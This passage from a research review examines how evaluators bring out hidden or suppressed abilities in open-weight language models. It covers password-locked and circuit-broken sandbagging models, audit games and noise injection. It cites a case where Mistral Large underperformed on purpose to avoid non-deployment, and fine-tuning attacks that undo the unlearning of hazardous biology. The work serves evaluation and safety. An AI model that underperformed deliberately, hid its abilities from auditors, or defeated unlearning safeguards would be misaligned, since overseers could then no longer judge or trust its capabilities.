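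Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model, with reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a set of 7,500 school-level word problems. Its accuracy on problems held back from training rose from 76 to 91 per cent. The 26 bytes of trained parameters can hardly contain a method for understanding and solving word problems. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and only had to change its style, perhaps by writing longer answers.

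Finding the edit took far more than 26 bytes of feedback. Three passes through the problems with four attempts at each make 90,000 graded answers. A short edit can take a lot of work to find, so its length and the effort needed to find it are separate criteria.

The length of a successful edit also depends on the training method used to find it. When Morris and colleagues trained the same thirteen numbers on demonstrations, the model reached only 83 per cent, and this method generally needed edits 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning. They attribute this to the many details in a demonstration that don't affect whether the answer is right, all of which the model is trained to store. The right-or-wrong grade used in reinforcement learning carries at most one bit of information. Finding a long edit that works therefore doesn't prove that a much shorter one would have failed.

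Much of the jump from 76 to 91 may have come from repairing a poor test set-up. In another comparison in the same paper, which takes its baseline from earlier work, the untrained model scored 88.2 per cent on GSM8K and the thirteen-number version scored 91.8. Repairing the set-up would still count as revealing an ability, but a better prompt might have done the same. The gain on harder material is more impressive. Across six mathematics tests, the average rose from 40.3 to 50.1, about two thirds of the improvement that came from training all 7.6 billion weights.

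The experiments covered only mathematics. Very small edits improved Llama models much less than Qwen models, and Morris and colleagues mention that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. If so, the edits may partly have revealed Qwen's memory of them.

### One constant shift per layer

An edit can also be restricted in what it is able to compute. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, examined LoRA, a common kind of adapter, in 18 models. A LoRA adds a small trained matrix ΔW to a weight matrix, so for an input x it adds ΔW z(x) to the result, where z(x) is the signal arriving at that matrix. If μ is the average signal over many inputs, the addition splits into two parts:

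ΔW z(x) = ΔW μ + ΔW (z(x) − μ).

The first part is the same for every input, and the second varies. On 17 tests of reasoning and knowledge, the constant part alone kept 85 per cent of the improvement.

The researchers then trained a constant directly, as one list of numbers per layer that is added to the signal regardless of the input. Average accuracy was 0.746 with the constant, 0.745 with the LoRA and 0.620 for the unadapted models. Because the constant is the same for every question, any difference between a model's answers to different questions must come from the original model. Gröger and colleagues conclude that the models already had the expertise and that the constant only led them to use it.

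Two of their other tasks, a letter cipher and a lookup table of words, show the limits of this argument. Both used arbitrary rules that no model could have learned in pretraining. The constant part of the LoRA did worst on these tasks but still kept 74 per cent of the gain, and a directly trained shift answered as well as the LoRA. Gröger and colleagues' explanation is that the adaptation adds the table, while the original model provides the ability to use one.

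A constant shift can therefore supply information as well as reveal an ability. The shift is large enough to hold a substitution for 26 letters, which takes at most 122 bits, because for a model with 1.5 billion parameters it consists of about 40,000 numbers. The difference between 74 and 85 per cent is also too small to separate revealing an ability from supplying it. On the 17 tests, removing the constant part and keeping the rest still left 61 per cent of the gain, so the constant part was often sufficient but not necessary.

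Better evidence comes from OLMo-2-7B, whose developers published copies saved during pretraining. Gröger and colleagues tried to make each copy answer in 42 non-Latin writing systems. After 9 billion tokens, a LoRA worked for 40 to 42 of the writing systems, but a constant shift worked for only 7 or 8. After 105 billion tokens, the shift worked for 38 to 41. The shift had the same number of parameters both times, so the improvement must have come from what the model learned in between.

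They also tested something close to the dictionary prompt. Putting the whole 26-word table in the prompt, with four worked examples, raised the average score on the two arbitrary tasks by 0.02, while a LoRA raised it by 0.87. The models failed to use the information in the prompt, so excluding every prompt that contains a dictionary would exclude some that supply very little ability in practice.

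### Excess description length

These results all bound the information in the finished edit. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, instead measure how much useful information a model takes from its training data. A model that assigns probability p to the correct answer needs −log₂ p bits to encode it, so a surprising answer costs more. Let ℓᵢ be the cost of the i-th training answer just before the model trains on it, and L the average cost of a new answer after training ends. For n examples, the excess description length is

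EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − nL.

Suppose two people have identical copies of a model and the same training program, but only the first has the answers. She sends them one at a time, encoded using the model's current predictions, and both people train their copies on each answer before she sends the next. The sum in brackets is the total amount she sends. The last term is the amount she would have to send for n new answers using the trained model, so the difference is what the model has learned that carries over to new questions.

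Take two models trained on the same four examples, with invented figures:

| Model | Cost of each answer before training on it (bits) | Cost of a new answer afterwards | EDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 5.5 − 2 = 3.5 |
| B | 4, 3.5, 2.5, 1.5 | 0.5 | 11.5 − 2 = 9.5 |

A and B would have the same score before training and the same score after it. But A needed only one example, which suggests that it already had the ability and only had to find out what the task was, while B had to learn something from every example. Donoway and colleagues illustrate this with the question "What is 2 + 2?", to which "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" are all possible responses. One demonstration shows which kind of response the questioner wants.

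When training only elicits an ability, they argue, EDL per example falls steadily as the data grows. When training teaches a new ability, EDL per example can rise at first, because the model has to learn several pieces before it can generalise. They support this distinction with an experiment in which teaching models multiplication beforehand meant that training on a later task elicited an ability instead of teaching one, and reduced the information required by a factor of roughly 10 to 100.

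Donoway and colleagues acknowledge that their measure has limits. It depends on the training algorithm, so a poor algorithm can make an existing ability look new. It measures improvement in prediction but doesn't show how the model achieves it. They define it only for training on known answers, so it doesn't yet apply to reinforcement learning, which produced the thirteen-number result.

Hidden facts pose a more serious problem. If the training answers are random and have no bearing on the test answers, the expected EDL is zero, however many answers the model memorises. The biographies nearly fit this case, because one person's salary gives no information about another's. El Feghali and colleagues fine-tuned the public configuration on half of the biographies and compared it with two models that had not seen any of them before fine-tuning. All three learned the training half at similar rates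 and recalled none of the other half. Apart from any contribution from learning the format, EDL would be near zero for all three, including the one whose keyed configuration could recall every answer.

Asking about the same people in training and testing would not help, because EDL would then be large for all three models. If training started from the keyed configuration, there would be nothing left to learn. EDL therefore describes one configuration under one training procedure, and an evaluator can't infer from its value for the public configuration, whether low or high, what a key would reveal.

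### The free-energy account

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, start from the probabilities of a model's answers. Let p(y) be the original model's probability for answer y, and R(y) the reward for giving it. Training that maximises reward while penalising distance from the original model, measured by KL divergence, leads in the ideal case to new probabilities

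q(y) = p(y) × exp(R(y)/β) / Z.

Here β sets the strength of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The name comes from physics, where a similar formula describes a system that minimises its free energy. Li and Liu show that training on demonstrations fits the same form, with the demonstrations in place of the reward.

The formula multiplies existing probabilities, so it can make a rare answer common but cannot produce one that the model never gives. Suppose a model answers a question correctly once in 1,000 attempts. A correct answer earns a reward of 1, and any other answer earns 0. With β at 0.2, the share of correct answers rises to 13 per cent. With β at 0.1, it rises to 96 per cent. In a test that allowed one attempt per question, this would look like a new ability, although the original model would have found the answer in a few thousand attempts.

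Li and Liu call this elicitation. They call it creation when training changes what the model can practically reach, which may happen through search, tools or new information. Prompts raise the same problem for them as unlimited edits do, because a language model gives every possible text some probability and so, strictly speaking, can already produce any text. They therefore define a model's "accessible support" as the behaviour it can produce within finite budgets for sampling, search and training. They don't offer a single way to measure it, and the result depends on the budget.

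This account is helpful for fine-tuning, but a key works differently. Someone guessing at random would hit a given salary about once in 400,000 attempts, and a grader who recognised the right figure would be supplying it. On this account, the biographies are beyond the practical reach of the public configuration, which is correct. But applying the key replaces that configuration's probabilities with another model's instead of reweighting them, and the formula doesn't describe that other model.

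### Reachable with what resources

Li and Liu's dependence on a budget is a weakness in a theory of what models possess, but it is what an evaluator needs. A release decision concerns what particular people could do with the weights. Let B stand for a party's resources: computing power, data, skill, other models, and any keys. Let 𝒯(B) be the transformations that this party could find and apply. The highest reachable score, M, then depends on B as well:

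M(θ, B) = the maximum of s(T(θ)) over all T in 𝒯(B).

The matched permutation belongs in this set only for someone who already has a CIFAR10 network or could train one, and such a person gains little from rearranging another network. The keyed configuration belongs in the set for anyone who has the key. Whether it belongs there for anyone else depends on how hard the key is to find. The same file can therefore have two upper limits, and an evaluator who reports only one should state whom it applies to.

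To separate revealing from supplying, the evaluator also needs a comparison. Let θ₀ be a similar model that never learned the ability in question, and give the same party the same resources. The difference

M(θ, B) − M(θ₀, B)

is what the released weights contribute. If fine-tuning raises the released model to 0.78 and the comparison model to 0.75, nearly all of the ability came from the fine-tuning data. If the comparison model reaches only 0.30, most of it came from the weights. The first term still matters by itself, because a party that can reach a dangerous score from either model is dangerous in both cases.

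The comparison is easy with the biographies. If an attacker fine-tunes on half of them without the key, the difference on the other half is zero. The difference is close to 1 for someone with the key, because the same model before private fine-tuning could have recalled the facts only by luck. The comparison model is hard to obtain for dangerous abilities, because somebody has to pretrain it without the relevant material, as Roland and colleagues did on a small scale. An existing weaker model is a poor substitute, since it may also be worse at learning from the fine-tuning data.

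Keys unknown to the evaluator are the hardest to include in B. The evaluator could allow for any secret up to a certain length, but 5.85 KiB holds about a thousand words of plain English, which might be enough to write out a dangerous procedure. A limit of a few hundred bits is safer. It would cover a key generated from a seed and the thirteen-number edit, while leaving almost no room to supply anything. The program that turns the secret into an edit would have to be fixed in advance, because otherwise the program could contain the ability.

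A longer key can also count as revealing an ability rather than supplying it, if whoever made the key drew it without reference to the task. El Feghali and colleagues describe how they drew theirs. An evaluator who receives a file of swaps from a developer would have to check records of how the swaps were chosen, or apply the same swaps to a comparison model prepared for them and see whether the ability still appears.

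## What fine-tuning recovers from locked models

An evaluator who fine-tunes a model and sees no improvement can't tell whether the ability was missing or the fine-tuning was too weak to bring it out. To test how well fine-tuning works, researchers hide an ability in a model, usually behind a password in the prompt, and measure how much of it fine-tuning recovers without the password. In most of these experiments, it has recovered nearly all of the ability. But a key that rearranges the weights hides an ability differently, so fine-tuning may not work as well there.

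### Building a lock with a known answer

Greenblatt and colleagues made each of their password-locked models by training a model that was strong at the task on its own answers and a weak model's answers to the same problems. Each training example showed the strong model's answer if the prompt contained the password and the weak model's answer otherwise. The password was the sentence "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", which they put before and after the problem. Most of the prompts without it contained some other phrase, so the model had to learn this particular sentence rather than react to any added text.

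The experimenters know two scores for the finished model: the score without the password, s₀, and the score with it, s₁. If somebody without the password raises the score to s, the share of the hidden ability they have recovered is

(s − s₀) / (s₁ − s₀).

For example, if a model scores 0.10 without the password and 0.50 with it, and fine-tuning brings it to 0.40, the share recovered is 0.30 / 0.40, or 75 per cent. An evaluator of an ordinary model can't calculate this share because they don't know s₁.

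Greenblatt and colleagues locked models on four main tasks. The numbers in the models' names give their approximate size in billions of parameters.

| Task | Problems | Strong model | Weak model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing programs | 3,837 | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 12,500 | Deepseek-7B-Math | Pythia-1B |
| Explaining the mistake in a program | 3,726 | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B |
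| Multiple-choice exam (MMLU) | 15,439 | Mistral-7B | Pythia-7B |

They set aside 30 per cent of the problems for elicitation and another 20 per cent for scoring.

### One demonstration is often enough

On the three tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations were not much better than four. MMLU, where each answer is a single letter, took a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that the long-answer tasks took fewer because a whole program or worked solution contains more information than one letter and is harder to memorise.

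On the task of explaining mistakes, fine-tuning never raised the locked model's score to the level it reached with the password, however many demonstrations Greenblatt and colleagues used. The strong model had learned this task by reinforcement learning and outperformed a model trained on the reference explanations. When the researchers used the strong model's own answers as demonstrations, the locked model came very close to its score with the password.

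Fine-tuning also unlocked performance on problems unlike those in the demonstrations. Demonstrations from one area of mathematics fully unlocked the other areas, and results across MMLU subjects were usually good too, though they varied by subject. This happened even when Greenblatt and colleagues gave each subject its own password. They suggest that "give correct answers" is easier for the model to learn than "give correct answers in biology". However, the locks with several passwords were weaker to begin with, as the models performed better without a password than they should have.

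Some of this ease may come from how the researchers made the locks. On two of the four tasks, even fine-tuning on the weak model's poor answers slightly raised the score, which suggests that almost any further training can disturb such a lock. Jain and colleagues had already found that fine-tuning sometimes adds only a thin wrapper around an existing ability. To test a deeper lock, Greenblatt and colleagues trained small models with 18 million parameters from scratch to apply a chain of simple functions to four numbers, with the password in the training data from the beginning. Fine-tuning unlocked these models too, but it took two to four times as many demonstrations as for models locked after their initial training.

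Greenblatt and colleagues also warn that the hidden abilities were unusually prominent, because the researchers had trained the strong models specifically to do well on each task before locking them. An ability that a model picked up incidentally during pretraining and has never used could take many more examples to bring out.

### When good demonstrations are missing

Poor demonstrations limit what fine-tuning recovers. When Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned locked models on answers from Llama-7B, a weaker model that was often wrong, the locked models ended up better than Llama-7B but often far below their own scores with the password. Adding more such answers did not bring them up to those scores. Greenblatt and colleagues think this result weakens the conclusions that can be drawn from evaluations like Anthropic's tests of Claude 3's weapons-related and cyber abilities, which fine-tuned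 the model on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

Reinforcement learning can help when people can recognise good answers but can't write them. In one version, Greenblatt and colleagues had the locked model attempt 640 problems, trained it on the 64 best attempts, and then repeated the process with the improved model. Over 50 rounds, this recovered most of the hidden ability at writing programs and explaining mistakes. It did worse on mathematics, because a model imitating Pythia-1B rarely found a correct solution for training to reinforce. Even these results probably overstate how well the method works. The researchers had first trained the weak models to imitate the strong ones, which made the locked models' attempts better than they might otherwise have been.

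Dangerous abilities are hard to test with either method. To find out whether a model can match a world-leading specialist in pathogen design, an evaluator would need demonstrations that only such a specialist could write, or a reliable way to grade the model's attempts. Grading some tasks might require laboratory work.

### Stronger locks and conflicting results

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) compared several elicitation methods on password-locked models and on a tougher version that added circuit breaking. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) describes circuit breaking as retraining that pushes internal representations away from their original values. Without the password, a circuit-broken model differs from an unlocked one in its internal representations as well as its answers.

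*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) reports that Hofstätter and colleagues could bring out hidden abilities with either prompting or fine-tuning, but that only fine-tuning worked for writing code. Steering, which adds a fixed signal to the model's internal activity, failed, and Hofstätter's team recommended fine-tuning.

Le and colleagues then found a form of steering that did work, and it helps to explain why password locks open so easily. At some layer, let h be the list of numbers that represents the model's internal signal. Take the average signal when the model answers honestly, subtract the average when it underperforms, and scale the difference to length 1. Call the result v. The number hᵀv measures how far the signal lies in the honest direction, and the method replaces it with t, its average value in honest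 answers:

h′ = h − (hᵀv)v + tv.

In one model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, hᵀv was about −28 in the locked state and 68 in the unlocked state. As the researchers raised it from the locked value towards the unlocked one, accuracy stayed low for more than half the distance and then rose steeply. Setting hᵀv to zero left it below the point where accuracy rose, and recovered only 26 per cent of the hidden ability. Setting it to t in a few layers recovered between 94 and 101 per cent across eleven password-locked models of up to 32 billion parameters, about as much as fine-tuning did. The locked models could evidently still do everything needed for a good answer, but the lock kept them from using that ability.

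An auditor couldn't always use this method, because finding v and t requires some examples of the model answering honestly. Le and colleagues got those examples from the password-locked models by supplying the password. The method also failed on a circuit-broken model, which diverted its internal signals again after each edit.

Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) had much less success with fine-tuning. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, they tested four Mistral models of the kinds used in *The Elicitation Game*. They report results as percentages of correct answers.

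| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
| Fine-tuning an adapter | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |
| Adjusting selected attention heads | 52.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 39.2 |
| Random noise in the weights | 15.6 | 15.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

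On the simple locks, putting five examples in the prompt worked much better than fine-tuning. On the circuit-broken base model, fine-tuning did better. The most likely reason for fine-tuning's poor results is too little data. Niyigaba and colleagues fine-tuned on only four demonstrations in their main experiments. If they did the same here, the result fits Greenblatt and colleagues' finding that multiple-choice questions take a few hundred demonstrations. Results also varied widely between runs.

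Their own method, in the fourth row, trains a small set of adjustments to selected attention heads. They measured how strongly each head's output varied with the outputs of related heads, and chose the heads whose connections weakened most when the model underperformed. For the locked models, they started the reply with a phrase that committed the model to a correct answer, instead of using the password, and treated the result as a stand-in for honest behaviour.

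An evaluator who tried only one of these methods could have greatly underestimated the model. Fully fine-tuning the password-locked instruct model gave a score of about 18 per cent, while putting five examples in a prompt gave 51 per cent. The best result across several methods is a safer estimate of what a model can do, but it is still only a minimum.

### An audit with innocent models

In the experiments so far, the researchers knew that every model was hiding something. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, ran an experiment closer to a real audit. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to work out which ones were underperforming and on which tests.

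Two of the five models, Cedar and Oak, were sandbaggers. The red team had trained both from Llama-3.3-70B to imitate the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B unless they received a password. Cedar underperformed on many tasks, and its password was a string of reserved symbols that the original model had never used in training. Oak underperformed only on hacking exercises in which it had to find a hidden string on a computer. Its password was a tool description indented by two spaces instead of the usual four.

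The other three models were benign but had features meant to arouse suspicion. Baobab overused double negatives, and Maple sometimes switched languages mid-argument. Yew was a copy of the 8-billion-parameter model with idle layers added to make it look bigger.

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours but could not train the five models. It classified one of them correctly and concluded that only Cedar was fit to deploy. In the second phase, it had another 80 hours and could fine-tune the models. For each test, it took one transcript of a stronger model solving a problem, trained on that transcript many times, and kept the version that scored best on the test.

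On every task the blue team tried, this raised Cedar's score above the one it got with the password. The team ran out of time before it could train Oak on a hacking exercise. Taylor and colleagues did so after the game, and Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points.

But the innocent models improved as well. Baobab gained 10 points on a difficult science test, and so did the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B, which the blue team used for comparison, on a set of reasoning problems. Gains at noughts and crosses were far larger, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could win by copying the moves in the transcript. The blue team couldn't clearly distinguish a sandbagger's improvement from an innocent model's, so it still classified only two of the five models correctly.

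Oak's result shows that the score with the password isn't always the most a model can achieve. The password raised its score by only 13 points, so by the formula for password-locked models, fine-tuning recovered about 270 per cent of the hidden ability. The transcript probably also helped with something unrelated to the lock, such as using the tools properly. This extra gain is misleading when the aim is to detect sandbagging, but the higher score is the relevant one for estimating what other people could do with the weights, whatever caused it.

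However, fine-tuning on one task recovered a different hidden ability only when the same lock covered both. Training Cedar on one science question raised its score on the hacking exercises by 17 points, because a single lock covered many tasks. Oak's lock was narrow, and training it on reasoning problems or programming did not improve its hacking. Greenblatt and colleagues found that training on one subject unlocked others, but their locks covered all of those subjects. An evaluator who doesn't suspect a particular ability, or has no correct example of it, could therefore fine-tune on related tasks and miss it.

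Taylor and colleagues also warn that a model could resist reinforcement learning by underperforming so consistently that it produces too few good answers to reinforce. Training on supervised examples avoids this problem because the good answers don't come from the model being trained. But a model might also perform well whenever it appears to be in training and keep underperforming otherwise. Experiments on password-locked models don't test for this, since those models follow a fixed rule that their makers trained into them.

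### Adding noise to the weights

Adding random noise to the weights requires no correct demonstrations at all. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, reasoned that noise should make an honest model worse, but might disrupt whatever makes a sandbagging model underperform before it ruins the ability itself. They tried noise at about a hundred strengths, with five random draws, and calculated an improvement ratio:

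improvement ratio = best score with noise / score without noise.

For models that weren't sandbagging, the ratio stayed between 1.00 and 1.14. For sandbagging models it ranged from 1.18 to 10.3. Most of these were ordinary models prompted to answer badly, but two were password-locked, with ratios of 5.0 and 3.1. Tice and colleagues also tested Mistral Large in a setting where it came across a note that doing well at arithmetic would prevent its deployment. Although nobody had told it to underperform, its score on 30 problems fell to about 67 per cent. Two of the noisy versions got all 30 right.

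A high ratio doesn't always mean a high score. A model whose score rises from 2 to 10 per cent has a ratio of 5, even if it could have scored 80 per cent.

The method did much worse when Taylor and colleagues tried it on Cedar and Oak after the game. The average ratio was 1.094 on tasks where the models were sandbagging and 1.038 where they weren't. At those ratios, a model that starts at 40 per cent would rise to 43.8 per cent in the first case and 41.5 per cent in the second. The ratios varied from task to task by more than the difference between the two averages, so an evaluator could not have relied on them to tell whether a model was sandbagging.

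In Taylor and colleagues' tests, models that were only prompted to underperform still reached ratios of about 2. This suggests that noise is better at making a model ignore an instruction than at undoing a lock trained into the weights. Consistent with this, noise later failed on all eleven of Le and colleagues' password-locked models and did worse than every other method in Niyigaba and colleagues' tests. A large improvement under noise is therefore a good reason to investigate further, but the lack of one is very weak evidence that a model has no hidden capabilities.

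### From passwords to keys

El Feghali and colleagues hid 400 biographies behind a key in a Tiered Language Model. Fine-tuning the public configuration on half of them, without the key, recovered none of the other half, even after 100 passes through the data. The model learned the half it was trained on within a few passes, about as fast as an ordinary model and a copy of the tiered model saved before the biographies were added.

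If the public configuration had contained a gate like the one Le and colleagues found, training on 200 people would probably have opened it for the other 200. In Greenblatt and colleagues' locked models, unlocking generalized across subjects and even across passwords. The biography test is good evidence that a key works differently from a password. In a password-locked model, the weights are already in the right places, and training only has to change when the model uses them. In the public configuration of a tiered model, the swapped neurons and attention heads sit in the wrong layers, so there may be no working route to the hidden facts for training to open.

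Adding noise to the weights is unlikely to work better than fine-tuning. El Feghali and colleagues didn't try it, but the key swaps hundreds of pairs of whole neurons, and small random changes would almost never have the same effect.

Adding fine-tuning to the list of tested transformations would therefore make the evaluation look more thorough without making its upper limit on the model's capabilities any more accurate.

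### Why the biographies say little about skills

Because the test used biographies, it is only weak evidence, for anything other than isolated facts, that someone without the key can't recover a hidden ability by fine-tuning.

El Feghali and colleagues chose invented personal facts because an exact match on an invented salary is an unmistakable sign of a leak. But facts about one person can't be inferred from facts about another, so the score on the other half was bound to stay near zero without a leak.

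Skills, by contrast, carry over from one text to another. Fine-tuning an English model on half of a collection of Spanish texts will make it better at the other half too, whether or not its weights contain hidden Spanish, because the same words and grammar appear in both. A test on held-out text would therefore show an improvement in every model, and evaluators would have to check whether the model with the hidden skill improved faster.

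Fine-tuning might recover a locked skill more easily than locked random facts. A skill consists of many parts that support one another, and the public configuration could contain some of them in usable form even if it can't combine them. Each swapped neuron keeps its incoming and outgoing weights, and some may have moved to a layer where the signals are similar enough for them to be partly useful. Fine-tuning could then repair the connections instead of building the skill from nothing. Such fragments are much less useful for random facts, since part of one person's salary doesn't help recover anyone else's.

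The private training may instead leave nothing that fine-tuning can use. The three models learned the known biographies at similar speeds, which is some evidence for this. But the test covered only facts, and all three models learned so quickly that a modest advantage would have been hard to detect.

### A race between two models

The missing experiment would compare how fast two models learn the hidden skill. One is the public configuration of a tiered model whose key unlocks, for example, Spanish. The other has the same architecture and English pretraining but has never had a key or been trained on Spanish. The experimenter would fine-tune both on the same Spanish text, in the same order and with the same settings, and measure their error on new Spanish text throughout training.

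Let n(c) be the number of training tokens the public configuration needs to bring its error down to c, and n₀(c) the number the twin needs. The ratio

n₀(c) / n(c)

measures how much the hidden Spanish helps an attacker who doesn't have the key. If both models need 100 million tokens, the ratio is 1 and the attacker gains nothing from the hidden tier. If the public configuration needs only 10 million, the ratio is 10, and the attacker can save nine tenths of the data. The experimenter should repeat this for several values of c, because a hidden skill might help a great deal at the beginning and very little later on.

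A second twin, the copy of the tiered model saved before private fine-tuning, would help to explain any difference. Tiered pretraining could itself make a model quicker or slower to learn, even if the key unlocks nothing. This copy has been through the same pretraining, so a difference between it and the final model can only come from the private training. El Feghali and colleagues used both kinds of twin in the biography test, but they did not try the fine-tuning attack on Spanish or instruction following.

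The experiment also needs a positive control, such as a model of the same size with its Spanish locked behind a password. Fine-tuning should unlock that Spanish much faster than the twin can learn it. If the experiment failed to show this difference, it would be too insensitive for a ratio near 1 to be informative.

Roland and colleagues made this kind of comparison by removing a whole module from models and then fine-tuning them. Fine-tuning improved these models about as little as it improved models that had never trained on the subject. But removing a module deletes its weights from the file, while a tiered model still contains all the weights that hold the private skill.

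The comparison would take little compute on a small scale. El Feghali and colleagues pretrained the 180-million-parameter model in about 12 hours on eight processors, then taught it Spanish in another two and a half hours. For a large model and a dangerous skill, the most useful twin is the copy saved just before private fine-tuning. A developer who kept that copy could run the comparison without pretraining a second model, but an outside evaluator would have to ask the developer for it.

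## Testing edited versions of a model

Che and colleagues propose testing language models with a safety margin, much as engineers design buildings to withstand several times the expected load. An evaluator can't try every prompt, but can alter the model's weights or internal signals, which tests it more severely than prompts do. If the model still shows no dangerous ability, the evaluator has some reason to think that people who can only write prompts won't find one either.

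Simulated tampering, like ordinary testing, gives only a lower bound on a model's worst behaviour unless the evaluator also assumes that untested attacks do little better than the tested ones. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes simulated tampering as giving "tighter upper bounds" than ordinary tests, which requires that assumption.

Changes to a model can't be ranked on a single scale the way loads on a steel beam can, where a beam that holds three tonnes will also hold one. Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning take hours and adjust nearly every weight a little, while a Tiered Language Model's key moves about 5 per cent of the weights in milliseconds. Neither change is a larger version of the other, so surviving the first doesn't by itself show whether a model would survive the second. Only experiments can show whether one attack is a fair substitute for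 another.

The size of the safety margin also depends on who has the weights. If a company keeps them on its own computers and sells only prompt access, its customers cannot tamper with them as an evaluator can. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can tamper with it as freely as the evaluator, so the test has a margin only if the evaluator has more money, data or skill than that person.

### Eight ways to suppress knowledge

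Che and colleagues ran the most systematic experiment on this question. They applied eight unlearning methods, including representation rerouting, to Llama-3-8B-Instruct to try to remove its knowledge of hazardous biology without affecting its other knowledge. Each method trained the model on 1,600 hazardous biology passages, and most also used ordinary text to preserve its other abilities. The researchers measured its hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a four-option multiple-choice test.

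They attacked the resulting models in eleven ways. Five attacks used only prompts, which came from a person, another model or an automatic search. The other six tampered with the model itself: two disturbed its internal signals, one deleted the least important 15 per cent of its weights, and three fine-tuned it. The table gives WMDP-Bio scores for the best version from each method, with a conversation score from 0 to 1 in the last column.

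| Method | How it suppresses the knowledge | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Gradient Difference | Raises the error on hazardous text | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| RMU | Disturbs internal signals on hazardous text | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| RMU + LAT | As RMU, while under attack on internal signals | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
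| RepNoise | Makes those signals resemble noise | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| ELM | Imitates a model without the knowledge | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Representation rerouting | Makes the signals unlike the original ones | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| TAR | Trains against simulated fine-tuning | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| PB&J | Removes parts of the signal the knowledge relies on | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.78 |

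Tampering brought seven of the eight models back to at least 0.57. TAR held out, at 0.36, but it could barely hold a conversation. To allow for this, Che and colleagues gave each method an unlearning score:

(drop in WMDP-Bio − drop in general usefulness) / (0.70 − 0.25).

The denominator, 0.45, is the most that a method could lower the WMDP-Bio score, since guessing scores 0.25. General usefulness is a weighted average of two exams and the conversation test, which counts for half. Representation rerouting lowered WMDP-Bio by 0.44 and usefulness by 0.01, so it scored 0.43 / 0.45, or 0.96. TAR lowered them by 0.42 and 0.38, so it scored 0.04 / 0.45, or 0.09. TAR's resistance to tampering is therefore not much of an achievement, since a model that can do very little is also hard to misuse.

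The attacks needed little training. Che and colleagues report that fine-tuning reversed the unlearning within 16 steps, although their list of settings also includes runs of 25 and 50 steps. None used more than 400 passages. One attack took a single step on 64 passages of harmless biology and raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight unlearning methods. One step on those passages could hardly have taught the model hazardous biology, so for these six methods the knowledge must have survived the unlearning, and the fine-tuning only made it usable again.

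### Predicting attacks that nobody tried

Che and colleagues tested whether tampering can predict unknown prompt attacks. They saved eight versions of the model during training with each method and added one published TAR model, for a total of 65 models. They used the five prompt attacks to represent attacks an evaluator hadn't thought of. For 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack.

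The researchers also used a private prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute, known only to team members affiliated with the institute. This time fine-tuning did at least as well as the prompt attack on 60 of the 65 models. An evaluator who took the fine-tuned score as a limit would have been wrong about the other five, so the score is useful as a rule of thumb but not as a guarantee. The 65 models also aren't independent cases, because they all descend from one Llama model and nearly all come in groups of eight that share a training run.

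In other tests, fine-tuning and other weight edits did not always work better than prompts. On the original model, which had nothing to recover, the best prompt attack reached 0.75 and the best tampering attack 0.71. In a separate experiment, the team tried to make nine models comply with harmful requests. Tampering, tested on one question at a time, did not generally do better than a private multi-turn conversational attack.

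Che and colleagues also asked how much the eleven attacks have in common. Imagine a grid with a row for each model and a column for each attack, where each cell gives the rise in that model's WMDP-Bio score. Principal component analysis looks for a few fixed patterns across the columns that, added together in different amounts, come close to reproducing every row:

row ≈ average row + a × (pattern 1) + b × (pattern 2) + c × (pattern 3).

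If three attacks raised one model's score by 1, 2 and 5 points, a second model's by 2, 4 and 10, and a third's by 3, 6 and 15, a single pattern would account for all the differences between the models, because each set of increases is a multiple of 1, 2, 5. In the real grid, three patterns, combined in different amounts for each model, accounted for 89 per cent of the variation. The calculation gave more weight to models that had lost the hazardous knowledge but stayed useful. The attacks evidently tend to succeed or fail together, and Che and colleagues suggest that they exploit related mechanisms.

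This supports using a few attacks in place of many similar ones, but it can't support a claim about an attack that wasn't in the grid. Suppose the team had added a column for rearranging the weights with a secret key. None of the 65 models was trained to have a second configuration, so the new attack would have failed in much the same way on every model. Because the analysis subtracts each column's average, these near-identical failures would have added almost nothing to the variation, and the figure would have stayed close to 89 per cent. The key could still work perfectly on the next model. The figure also describes typical differences between models, while an upper limit depends on the worst case.

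### What the questions measure

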